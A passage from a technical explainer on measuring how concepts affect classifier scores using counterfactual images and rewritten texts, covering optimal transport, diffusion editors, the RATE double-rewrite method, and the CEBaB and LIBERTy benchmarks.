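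x* = g(c*, u), where u = g⁻¹(c, x)

The procedure infers everything about the photograph that the labels do not describe, keeps it fixed, and generates the image again with the new labels.

Invertibility alone does not determine a unique counterfactual for an image. As in the earlier example of lighting and hair colour, u can be rotated without changing the distribution of the pictures, and each rotation may pair the original with a different counterfactual. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues exclude the alternatives by requiring g to be monotone in u. If pictures varied only in brightness, this requirement would pair the brightest portrait without glasses with the brightest portrait with glasses.

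Images have many dimensions, so they have no single ranking to preserve. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which matches values of u to images to minimize the total squared distance between them. They prove that this match is unique and monotone when, among other conditions, both distributions have smooth enough densities over suitable regions.

In the grey hair example, assuming that ageing never removes grey hair gives an answer of 0.25. This assumption is plausible, but it rests on knowledge about ageing, because the data fit 0.4 equally well. It is harder to say whether the background details of two portraits should keep their order when someone puts on glasses.

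Identifying an average concept effect requires only the first assumption and overlap. Monotonicity is needed only to match each generated image to its original.

### Separating concepts that occur together

A representation is disentangled if each concept has its own part, which can change without altering the others. Image editing methods often rely on this property without being able to verify it. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) explicitly assumes that the factors that cause the label are independent of the spurious ones, and that an autoencoder can separate the two. However, spurious factors are a problem for an auditor precisely because they are correlated with the concept.

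Bjøru and colleagues trained StarGAN with classifiers that check whether each listed concept has the requested value in the edited picture. This training discourages the generator from adding grey hair whenever it makes someone old, but only if the list includes "grey hair" as well as "young". They inspected the pictures to check whether the concepts had been separated.

They also found that a yes-or-no label can damage the rest of the image. Their generator redraws every face labelled "young" to match its learned representation of a young face. A very young person may therefore look older, and someone who is almost old may look younger, even though the label hasn't changed. This could shift an age classifier's score even when the edit concerned only glasses.

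In Bjøru and colleagues' study, adding grey hair changed the age classifier's prediction from young to old for 58.0 per cent of the men and 18.1 per cent of the women it had classified as young. They acknowledge that the generated images with grey hair were comparatively poor, presumably because the training data contained few examples. Some of the gap between men and women could therefore come from the generator.

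Another test added stubble to images of young women whom the attractiveness classifier had rated unattractive. This changed the verdict with probability 0.139. There is no result for removing stubble, presumably because no woman in that group had any. The generator had to produce the combination of young woman and stubble, and there were no real photographs to compare it with.

*Intervening to learn and compose disentangled representations* (Markham, Chang and colleagues, 2025) includes a test for such inventions. Its artificial images have four coloured quadrants and a central object, with eight concepts that include the object's size and shape. The training data contained ordinary images and images in which one concept had been set by intervention. The generator then had to produce images with two concepts set at once, which were absent from the training data.

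They measured the distance between the generated images and the correct ones, so lower scores are better. For single interventions, their method scored 0.0149, and a standard autoencoder trained on the same images scored 0.0275. For the unseen pairs, the scores were 0.0273 and 0.0297. This smaller difference is about the size of the reported uncertainty, so learning each concept well did not guarantee good combinations.

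Markham and colleagues also prove that intervening on each concept separately is enough to identify how the network represents the concepts. The proof assumes that each concept is a linear function of the network's internal numbers, apart from noise, and that different internal numbers always produce different images. CelebA has no interventions, so they trained on photographs selected by attribute. The concepts then leaked into one another, as expected, because selecting portraits with glasses also selects more people in suits.

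Chen and colleagues measured a similar failure by resampling CelebA so that a hidden factor distorted the relation between youth and heavy makeup. In the reference data without this distortion, changing everyone from old to young raised the share with heavy makeup from 33 to 46 per cent. In generated images the share fell, from 46 to 30 per cent with a conditional autoencoder and from 51 to 35 per cent with a diffusion model. With either set of images, the estimated effect of youth on a perfect makeup detector would therefore be −0.16, when the correct value is 0.13.

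Chen and colleagues' candidate models gave too narrow a range for the share of old faces with heavy makeup. The four reported settings gave 40 to 57 per cent, but the correct share is 33 per cent, which falls within the Manski bounds of 26 to 73 per cent.

### Diffusion models as editors

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps to produce an image. Their images are much sharper than those from the autoencoders in the 2019 study, which makes them more realistic but does not separate correlated concepts.

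Classifier-free guidance, a common technique, can make the separation worse. The model predicts each step twice, with and without the description of the desired image, and exaggerates the difference. If the description lists glasses, age and sex, the exaggeration applies to all three. Adding glasses might then also make a woman look more stereotypically feminine. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) identifies this amplification and reduces it by guiding the changed attributes separately from those that should stay the same.

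Text instructions leave even more of the edit to the model. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* warns that a prompt contains no causal structure, so the model relies on correlations in its training data. As a result, even small edits can have spurious side effects. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) addresses this by adding an explicit causal model of the attributes to a text-to-image model. In *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) also try to combine causal editing with large pretrained generators.

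Auditors already use such editors on face classifiers. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) adds or removes attributes with a text-to-image model and records how the classifier's score changes. When the researchers added faces with edited makeup to the training data, a gender classifier's accuracy rose from 91 to 95 per cent. With edited bangs, an age classifier's accuracy rose from 68 to 96 per cent. The edits were useful for training, but these gains do not validate the measured effects, because faces in which the makeup and the hair changed together could also have improved the classifier.

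An image editor trained on other data can supply combinations that the analyst's own data lack. *BiasEdit* (2026) finds attributes that are correlated with the class and uses text-guided edits to break the correlation. It improved classifiers even when every training image followed the biased pattern. Because the training images contained none of the missing combinations, the information about them must have come from the pretrained models. The edits also bring in correlations that those models learned. A 2025 thesis, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, warns that generators trained on biased data may add stereotypical features to the images they edit.

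Some image editors preserve correlations between features on purpose. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a layer of named concepts into the generator, which removes the need for a separate classifier that works on noisy images. Users can switch a concept on or off, and the method changes the relevant regions while preserving the correlations between features. This makes the images more plausible, but if the editor preserves a correlation between glasses and suits, the change in the classifier's output will not measure the effect of glasses alone.

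## Using rewritten text as counterfactuals

An analyst can ask a person or a language model to change one concept in a text and nothing else. If the editor does exactly this, the concept effect is the average difference in score between the original and edited texts, as with generated portraits. The analyst then needs no labels for style or famous employers. An editor following instructions in ordinary language can also change concepts such as politeness, which no search-and-replace program could handle.

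In practice, editors change other things too, and sometimes they have to. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) gives the example of a restaurant review that praises the lobster "but" complains about a rude waiter. An editor who makes the waiter friendly also has to change "but" to "and". Language models often change much more than is necessary. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026), models revised essays that people had written in 2021, and significantly changed the meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar.

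### How unintended edits bring confounding back

To see what such edits do to an estimate, express the job classifier's score in points out of 100 and suppose that typos cost a letter 2 points:

score = 20 + 10C + 60Z − 2T

T is 1 if the letter contains typos, and mentioning leadership raises the score by 10 points. An informal letter with typos and no mention of leadership scores 18. A language model adds a leadership passage but also corrects the typos, which changes T from 1 to 0, and the new version scores 30. Of the 12-point difference, 2 points come from correcting the typos.

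For a letter that already mentions leadership, the error has the opposite sign, as with the blurred portraits. The original scores 28 and the rewrite, which removes both the mention of leadership and the typos, scores 20, so the difference is 8. If half the letters mention leadership and typos are equally common in both halves, these errors cancel in the overall average.

But suppose that all the letters without leadership contain typos and none of the others do. The average is then 11. Comparing the two groups of original letters, with style equally distributed between them, would give 12. A single rewrite removes only half of the confounding in this case because the letters without leadership still have their typos in one of the two versions being compared.

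### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues developed a method called RATE to deal with this problem. They designed it for reward models, which score a language model's answers and guide its training, but it works in the same way for any program that scores text. RATE compares two rewritten versions of a text and leaves the original out of the comparison:

1. Rewrite the text so that the concept takes the opposite value.
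2. Rewrite the result so that the concept returns to its original value.
3. Subtract the score of the rewritten version without the concept from the score of the rewritten version with it.
4. Average these differences separately for texts that originally had the concept and texts that didn't, then weight the two averages by the sizes of the groups.

The informal letter with typos and no leadership scores 18. Its first rewrite adds leadership and fixes the typos, and scores 30. The second rewrite removes leadership but leaves the typos fixed, so it scores 20. RATE gives 30 − 20 = 10, the correct effect. For the letter that started with leadership, the three scores are 28, 20 and 30, so RATE again gives 30 − 20 = 10.

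In symbols, write Re(x, c) for the rewrite of text x with concept value c, and x(c) for the perfect counterfactual. The error of one rewrite is

f(Re(x, c)) − f(x(c))

An analyst cannot calculate this error, because that would require the perfect counterfactual, but Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two conditions. Let B be the properties the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and D those it may change, such as spelling.

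**The unintended edits do not depend on whether the rewriter adds or removes the concept.** D has the same distribution after a rewrite in either direction. A rewriter that always corrects typos satisfies this condition.

**Their effect on the score is additive.** The score is f(x) = a(C, B) + b(D), so a change in D has the same effect whether or not the concept is present.

The expected difference between the two rewritten versions is then

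[a(1, B) + E b(D)] − [a(0, B) + E b(D)] = a(1, B) − a(0, B)

The two averages of b(D) cancel because the first condition makes them equal. The remaining term is the true effect for the original text, because the second condition makes that effect independent of D.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Reber and colleagues say the theorem shows only that the approach can work. The theorem is still useful because it identifies which kinds of error to look for.

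### Errors that do not cancel

Suppose that claiming leadership adds 10 points to a clean letter but only 4 to a letter with typos, because typos undermine the claim. An informal letter with typos then scores 18 without leadership and 22 with it. The rewriter corrects the typos both times, so RATE compares scores of 30 and 20 and estimates an effect of 10, but the effect for the letter as the applicant wrote it is 4. The estimate would be correct for an employer whose applicants all use a spelling checker.

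The first condition fails if the rewriter also makes 30 per cent of informal letters formal when it adds leadership, and makes those letters informal again when it removes leadership. For informal letters, RATE then gives 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28, the same error as with the generator that added suits along with glasses.

This error is hard to notice. Reber and colleagues suggest comparing the scores of the originals with those of the twice-rewritten texts, which have the same concept value. If the two distributions differ, the rewriter has changed something other than the concept. In their data from conversations with an AI assistant, the scores shifted after two rewrites meant to change only sentiment.

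The check detects lost typos because the second rewrite does not restore them, but RATE cancels errors of this kind. The check misses cases where the rewriter adds formality along with leadership and then removes both, because the second rewrite has the same score as the original. Running a formality detector on the first rewrites, like the suit detector for portraits, would reveal this problem.

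If the rewriter adds formality when it adds leadership but leaves formality in place when it removes leadership, RATE's estimate depends on whether the letters started with leadership. For informal letters that started without it, both rewrites are equally formal, and the estimate is 10. For informal letters that started with it, only the second rewrite adds formality, and the estimate is 28. A gap like this is a reason to inspect the rewrites, although the effect can also differ between the two groups for other reasons.

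Errors can also accumulate, so the second rewrite contains more of them than the first. If each rewrite loses detail worth 1 point, RATE gives 29 − 18 = 11 for informal letters that started without leadership and 28 − 19 = 9 for those that started with it. The average over all these letters is right only if the two groups are the same size.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this kind of accumulation. They asked 19 language models to edit documents from 52 professional fields and then reverse the edit. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merge them. A perfect editor would recover the original and score 100. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8 after one round trip, 93.5 after two and 80.9 after ten.

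GPT-4o scored 45.6 after a single round trip, and Reber and colleagues used a version of it to produce their rewrites. These tasks were much harder than changing the sentiment of a film review, so the figures don't measure the error rate of a concept rewrite. But they show that one edit can start from the mistakes of the previous one, whereas RATE's theorem assumes that errors after the second rewrite have the same distribution as errors after the first.

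The second rewrite may also make the concept absent in a different way from the original text. In Reber and colleagues' data, a neutral description of bouillabaisse was labelled as not positive and received a reward of 0.100. The rewriter first described the soup as "wonderful" (0.102) and then as "disappointing" (0.051). The single-rewrite estimate, which compares positive with neutral, is 0.002, and the double-rewrite estimate, which compares positive with negative, is 0.052. Reber and colleagues advise using the method only on texts for which the concept is well defined.

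### Testing the double rewrite

Reber and colleagues compared the estimators with a known effect by choosing an irrelevant concept, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They misspelled some words in the reviews that started with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with a reward model. The first letter should have almost no effect on the score, but typos lower it.

In one example, 30 per cent of the words in a review were misspelled. The original review, which started with a vowel, scored −7.6. A rewrite starting with a consonant scored −5.6, as did a second rewrite that changed the start back to a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel compares the original with the first rewrite and is −2.0. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and is 0. Over the whole dataset, the simple comparison of groups and the single-rewrite estimate both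 became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

This test closely matches RATE's assumptions, since the rewriter corrected typos in both directions and there is no reason to expect the first letter of a review to interact with spelling. In a second test, Reber and colleagues measured how the length of a film review, which is harder to change in isolation, affects a sentiment classifier's output. They resampled the reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. In the most extreme sample, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

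The true effect of length was not known exactly, but there was little reason to expect it to be large, and resampling the reviews should not change it. The difference between long and short reviews grew strongly with the correlation. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the correlation increased, while RATE's estimate did not change. The pattern was similar for the effect of helpfulness on a reward model when the correlation between helpfulness and complexity varied.

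A stable estimate shows that the correlations in the sample are not biasing it, but it doesn't rule out an error that the rewriter makes every time. For example, if the rewriter always makes letters more formal when it adds a mention of leadership, the estimate will be too high regardless of what proportion of formal letters mention leadership.

Reward models are often criticised for favouring long answers. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with RATE than with the simple comparison, and suggest that the apparent bias may come mostly from other properties of long answers. One of the models they tested had been designed to reduce length bias. The RATE estimates suggest that it had improved less than the simple comparison indicated, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity.

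In one of their examples, the two rewriting methods give different estimates of the effect of length. A casual answer about computer games, written without capital letters, received a reward of 0.117. The model's longer version, which was also tidier, received 0.155. When the model shortened that version, the answer stayed tidy and received 0.147. Lengthening appears to add 0.038 with the single rewrite but only 0.007 with the double rewrite.

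Longer answers can still win often when the effect of length is small, because they often contain more information and RATE is meant to exclude the value of that information. A developer who wants to know whether training will produce longer answers also needs the raw difference.

### Human edits as the reference

Reber and colleagues tested RATE mostly where they expected the effect to be zero. To judge methods on concepts that do affect the score, researchers need reference effects. To get them, Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to change the reviewer's opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else constant. Their benchmark contains 15,089 original and edited texts.

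Five other people checked each text. In 99 per cent of the edits, a majority agreed that the intended opinion had changed as requested. But the editors often had to rewrite much of the review, and the checks covered only the four listed opinions and the overall rating. An edit could therefore also have changed the review's length or tone and still passed the checks.

Changing a review's description of the food from bad to good raised a classifier's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average and human readers' ratings by 1.84. The same change to the description of the service raised the classifier's rating by 1.42 stars but the human rating by only 0.98. Using the human ratings to estimate the concept effect on the classifier would therefore have underestimated its response to service.

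Abraham and colleagues then tested six explanation methods, including TCAV and CausaLM, against a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of good service on a review, the baseline finds another real review with good service and the same opinions on everything else, and takes the difference between their scores. No other method did better overall.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) replaced the human editor with ChatGPT in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. Their prompts name the concept to change and the confounders to hold fixed. If changing that concept would affect other concepts, the analyst can let them vary to estimate the total effect or hold them fixed to estimate a direct effect.

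They compared the resulting estimates with those from the human edits, using an error measure that is 0 for a perfect match. Rewrites from a prompt without examples had an average error of 0.32. Adding three examples to the prompt reduced it to 0.30, and averaging over ten rewrites of each review instead, without examples, reduced it to 0.29. The baseline of Abraham and colleagues had an error of 0.58, and choosing a review at random gave 0.66.

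Gat and colleagues also prove that counterfactual approximations rank concept effects correctly, assuming that the average prediction for the approximations equals the average under the real intervention. A rewriter that corrects typos can violate this assumption, so the theorem does not show that a particular model's rewrites will give the right ranking.

A much smaller model, trained on pairs of original and human-edited reviews, had the lowest error, 0.28. It had learned how these editors revise reviews, which helps when error is measured against their edits. The result does not show whether the human edits themselves are good counterfactuals.

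### Counterfactuals from a known process

The reference effects in LIBERTy, the benchmark by Toker and colleagues, come from the separate sets of causal equations they wrote for its three datasets.

| Dataset | Text | What the classifier predicts | Pairs for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
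| CV screening | Personal statement | One of three levels of applicant quality | 998 |

The equations first determine the concepts. In the CV data, for example, education is a level from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate):

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise)

The formula codes race, age group and gender as whole numbers starting from 0. Suppose a Black woman in the middle age group, with codes 0, 1 and 0, has a noise value of 0.05. The formula gives 0.45, which rounds to 0, so she has a high-school education. To construct her counterfactual as a man, Toker and colleagues keep the noise value, set gender to 1 and recalculate. The result is 0.85, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. They then recalculate everything that depends on education, including work experience, and have GPT-4o write the new statement.

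They compared explanation methods on three classifiers trained on the artificial texts and two general-purpose language models, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o. For the prompted rewrites, they used Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ranking was the reverse of the one on human edits:

| Method | Error against human edits | Error against LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted rewrite without examples | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 |
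| Matching with a network trained on the classification task | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The two studies used different classifiers and implementations, so the columns can be compared only by how they rank the methods. The other matching methods in LIBERTy had errors between 0.44 and 0.51. LEACE, the concept-erasure technique, had an error of 0.65, but Toker and colleagues could use it only on the disease data.

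They also measured how often each method correctly ranked two concept changes by their effect on a class probability. The best matching method was correct 74 per cent of the time, and prompted rewrites were correct 49 per cent of the time. Even the best method had an error of 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o, compared with 0.16 for DeBERTa, one of the trained classifiers. The network used for matching was also a DeBERTa model trained on the same task, which may have made that classifier easier to explain.

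Details of the prompt made a smaller difference. On the CV data, Toker and colleagues tried four versions and chose one that names the confounders to hold fixed and the concepts that may respond. They call it the best, but its error was 0.57, compared with 0.54 for a version called "Fix All". Despite its name, "Fix All" as printed lets the model adjust linked concepts. Prompted rewrites would not have outperformed matching with either version.

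### Why the two references disagree

Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both edit as little as possible, so a comparison with human edits tests how well a model imitates human editing. The success of the small model trained on human edits supports this view. But in LIBERTy, a change spreads through equations that the rewriting model was never given.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because prompted rewrites had their largest error on the disease data, at 0.67, compared with 0.47 for workplace violence and 0.52 for CV screening. In the disease data, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom, so changing most symptoms should not change any others.

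Another likely reason is that GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch instead of editing the original. In one printed pair, the only concept that changes is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new statement also says the applicant has led teams, which the original did not mention. If leadership raises a classifier's score, the reference effect of socioeconomic status includes that increase.

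Within LIBERTy this is correct, because the process that turns concepts into text includes GPT-4o and its writing patterns. The reference effects are exact for this process, but a different language model, prompt or set of equations could produce a different concept effect for the same classifier. These equations also cannot recover the noise behind a real applicant's letter. Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" because the texts and the process are synthetic.

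An auditor who wants to know whether the classifier itself rewards socioeconomic status would remove the added leadership claim. Careful human edits come closer to answering that question, while LIBERTy measures the effect of a change at the start of a particular writing process. The matching methods also have an advantage in LIBERTy because all their candidate texts come from the same process as the reference. Their success there does not show that they would work as well on real applicants' letters.

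Human readers gave the artificial pairs an average of 4.44 out of 5 for how plausible they were as an original and its counterfactual, but found only 85 per cent of the intended concept values in the CV statements. When GPT-4o omits a concept, the calculated effect is still the exact effect of the instruction given to GPT-4o, but the text given to the classifier doesn't contain the concept.

### Randomness in the writing

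A language model normally chooses each token partly at random. If it wrote the original and the counterfactual with separate random choices, the two texts could differ in content even when the concepts were identical. Toker and colleagues avoided this by switching off GPT-4o's random choices, but that made the texts repetitive. They therefore also gave the model invented personal details and a template based on real writing, and kept both the same within each pair.

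Turning off the randomness makes the result repeatable but does not keep the wording the same. One changed word in the instructions can alter an early sentence and everything after it, as the new claim about leading teams suggests. Such accidental differences may average out in a concept effect over many pairs if they are unrelated to the concept, but not if the analyst ignores the signs of the individual effects.

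Accidental rewording affects LIBERTy's measure of how sensitive a classifier is to a concept, which sums the absolute changes in class probabilities for each pair and averages the sums over pairs. If a concept has no effect, but rewording moves the probability of one of two classes up or down by 0.1 equally often, the average effect is 0. The measured sensitivity is 0.2, because the other class's probability also changes by 0.1. In the nurse interviews, Llama-3.1 had almost the same sensitivity to all seven concepts, between 0.208 and 0.227, and responses to rewording could produce this pattern.

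Toker and colleagues say general-purpose models have low sensitivity to race, gender and age because of their later training. GPT-4o's sensitivity to gender in the CV data was 0.208, compared with 0.432 for DeBERTa. But its sensitivity to race in the nurse interviews was 0.724, the highest of the five models.

An analyst can reduce the effect of accidental wording by generating several counterfactuals for each text and averaging their scores. The analyst can also record the random numbers that the language model used to write the original text and reuse them for the counterfactual. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) steers this kind of noise to produce counterfactual versions of student writing, and compares the results with those of prompts that ask for minimal edits. A letter written by a person has no recorded random numbers, so a program has to infer them as if a language model had written it.

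### Checking the rewrites

Exact edits are possible when the concept has its own sentence. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses some maths questions that include a sentence stating an opinion, and replaces or deletes that sentence so that the rest of the question stays the same. An analyst could insert a fixed sentence about leadership in the same way, although the result would apply only to that wording.

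Gender is harder to isolate. In texts about people's occupations, the same researchers have Claude Opus change pronouns, titles, first names and names inside e-mail addresses. Claude Sonnet then compares each rewrite with the input and the requested change, and the researchers discard rewrites that fail this check.

A second model can catch obvious mistakes but may miss subtle ones. Laban and colleagues compared general-purpose similarity measures, including judgments by GPT 5.4, with programs they wrote to check the content of each type of document. The general measures explained at most 25 per cent of the variation in the specialised scores. For the letters, separate detectors for formality, typos and famous employers would be more informative than asking a model whether anything else changed. Gat and colleagues used concept detectors to remove faulty rewrites from the training data for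 their matching method.

Discarding failed rewrites can also change the population. Suppose leadership adds 20 points to a formal letter and 10 to an informal one, and half the letters are formal. The average effect is 15. If the judge rejects half the rewrites of informal letters and none of the rewrites of formal letters, two thirds of the remaining pairs are formal and the average rises to 16.7. Giving each remaining informal pair twice the weight brings the average back to 15 if leadership has the same average effect in informal letters whose rewrites were rejected as in those whose rewrites passed.
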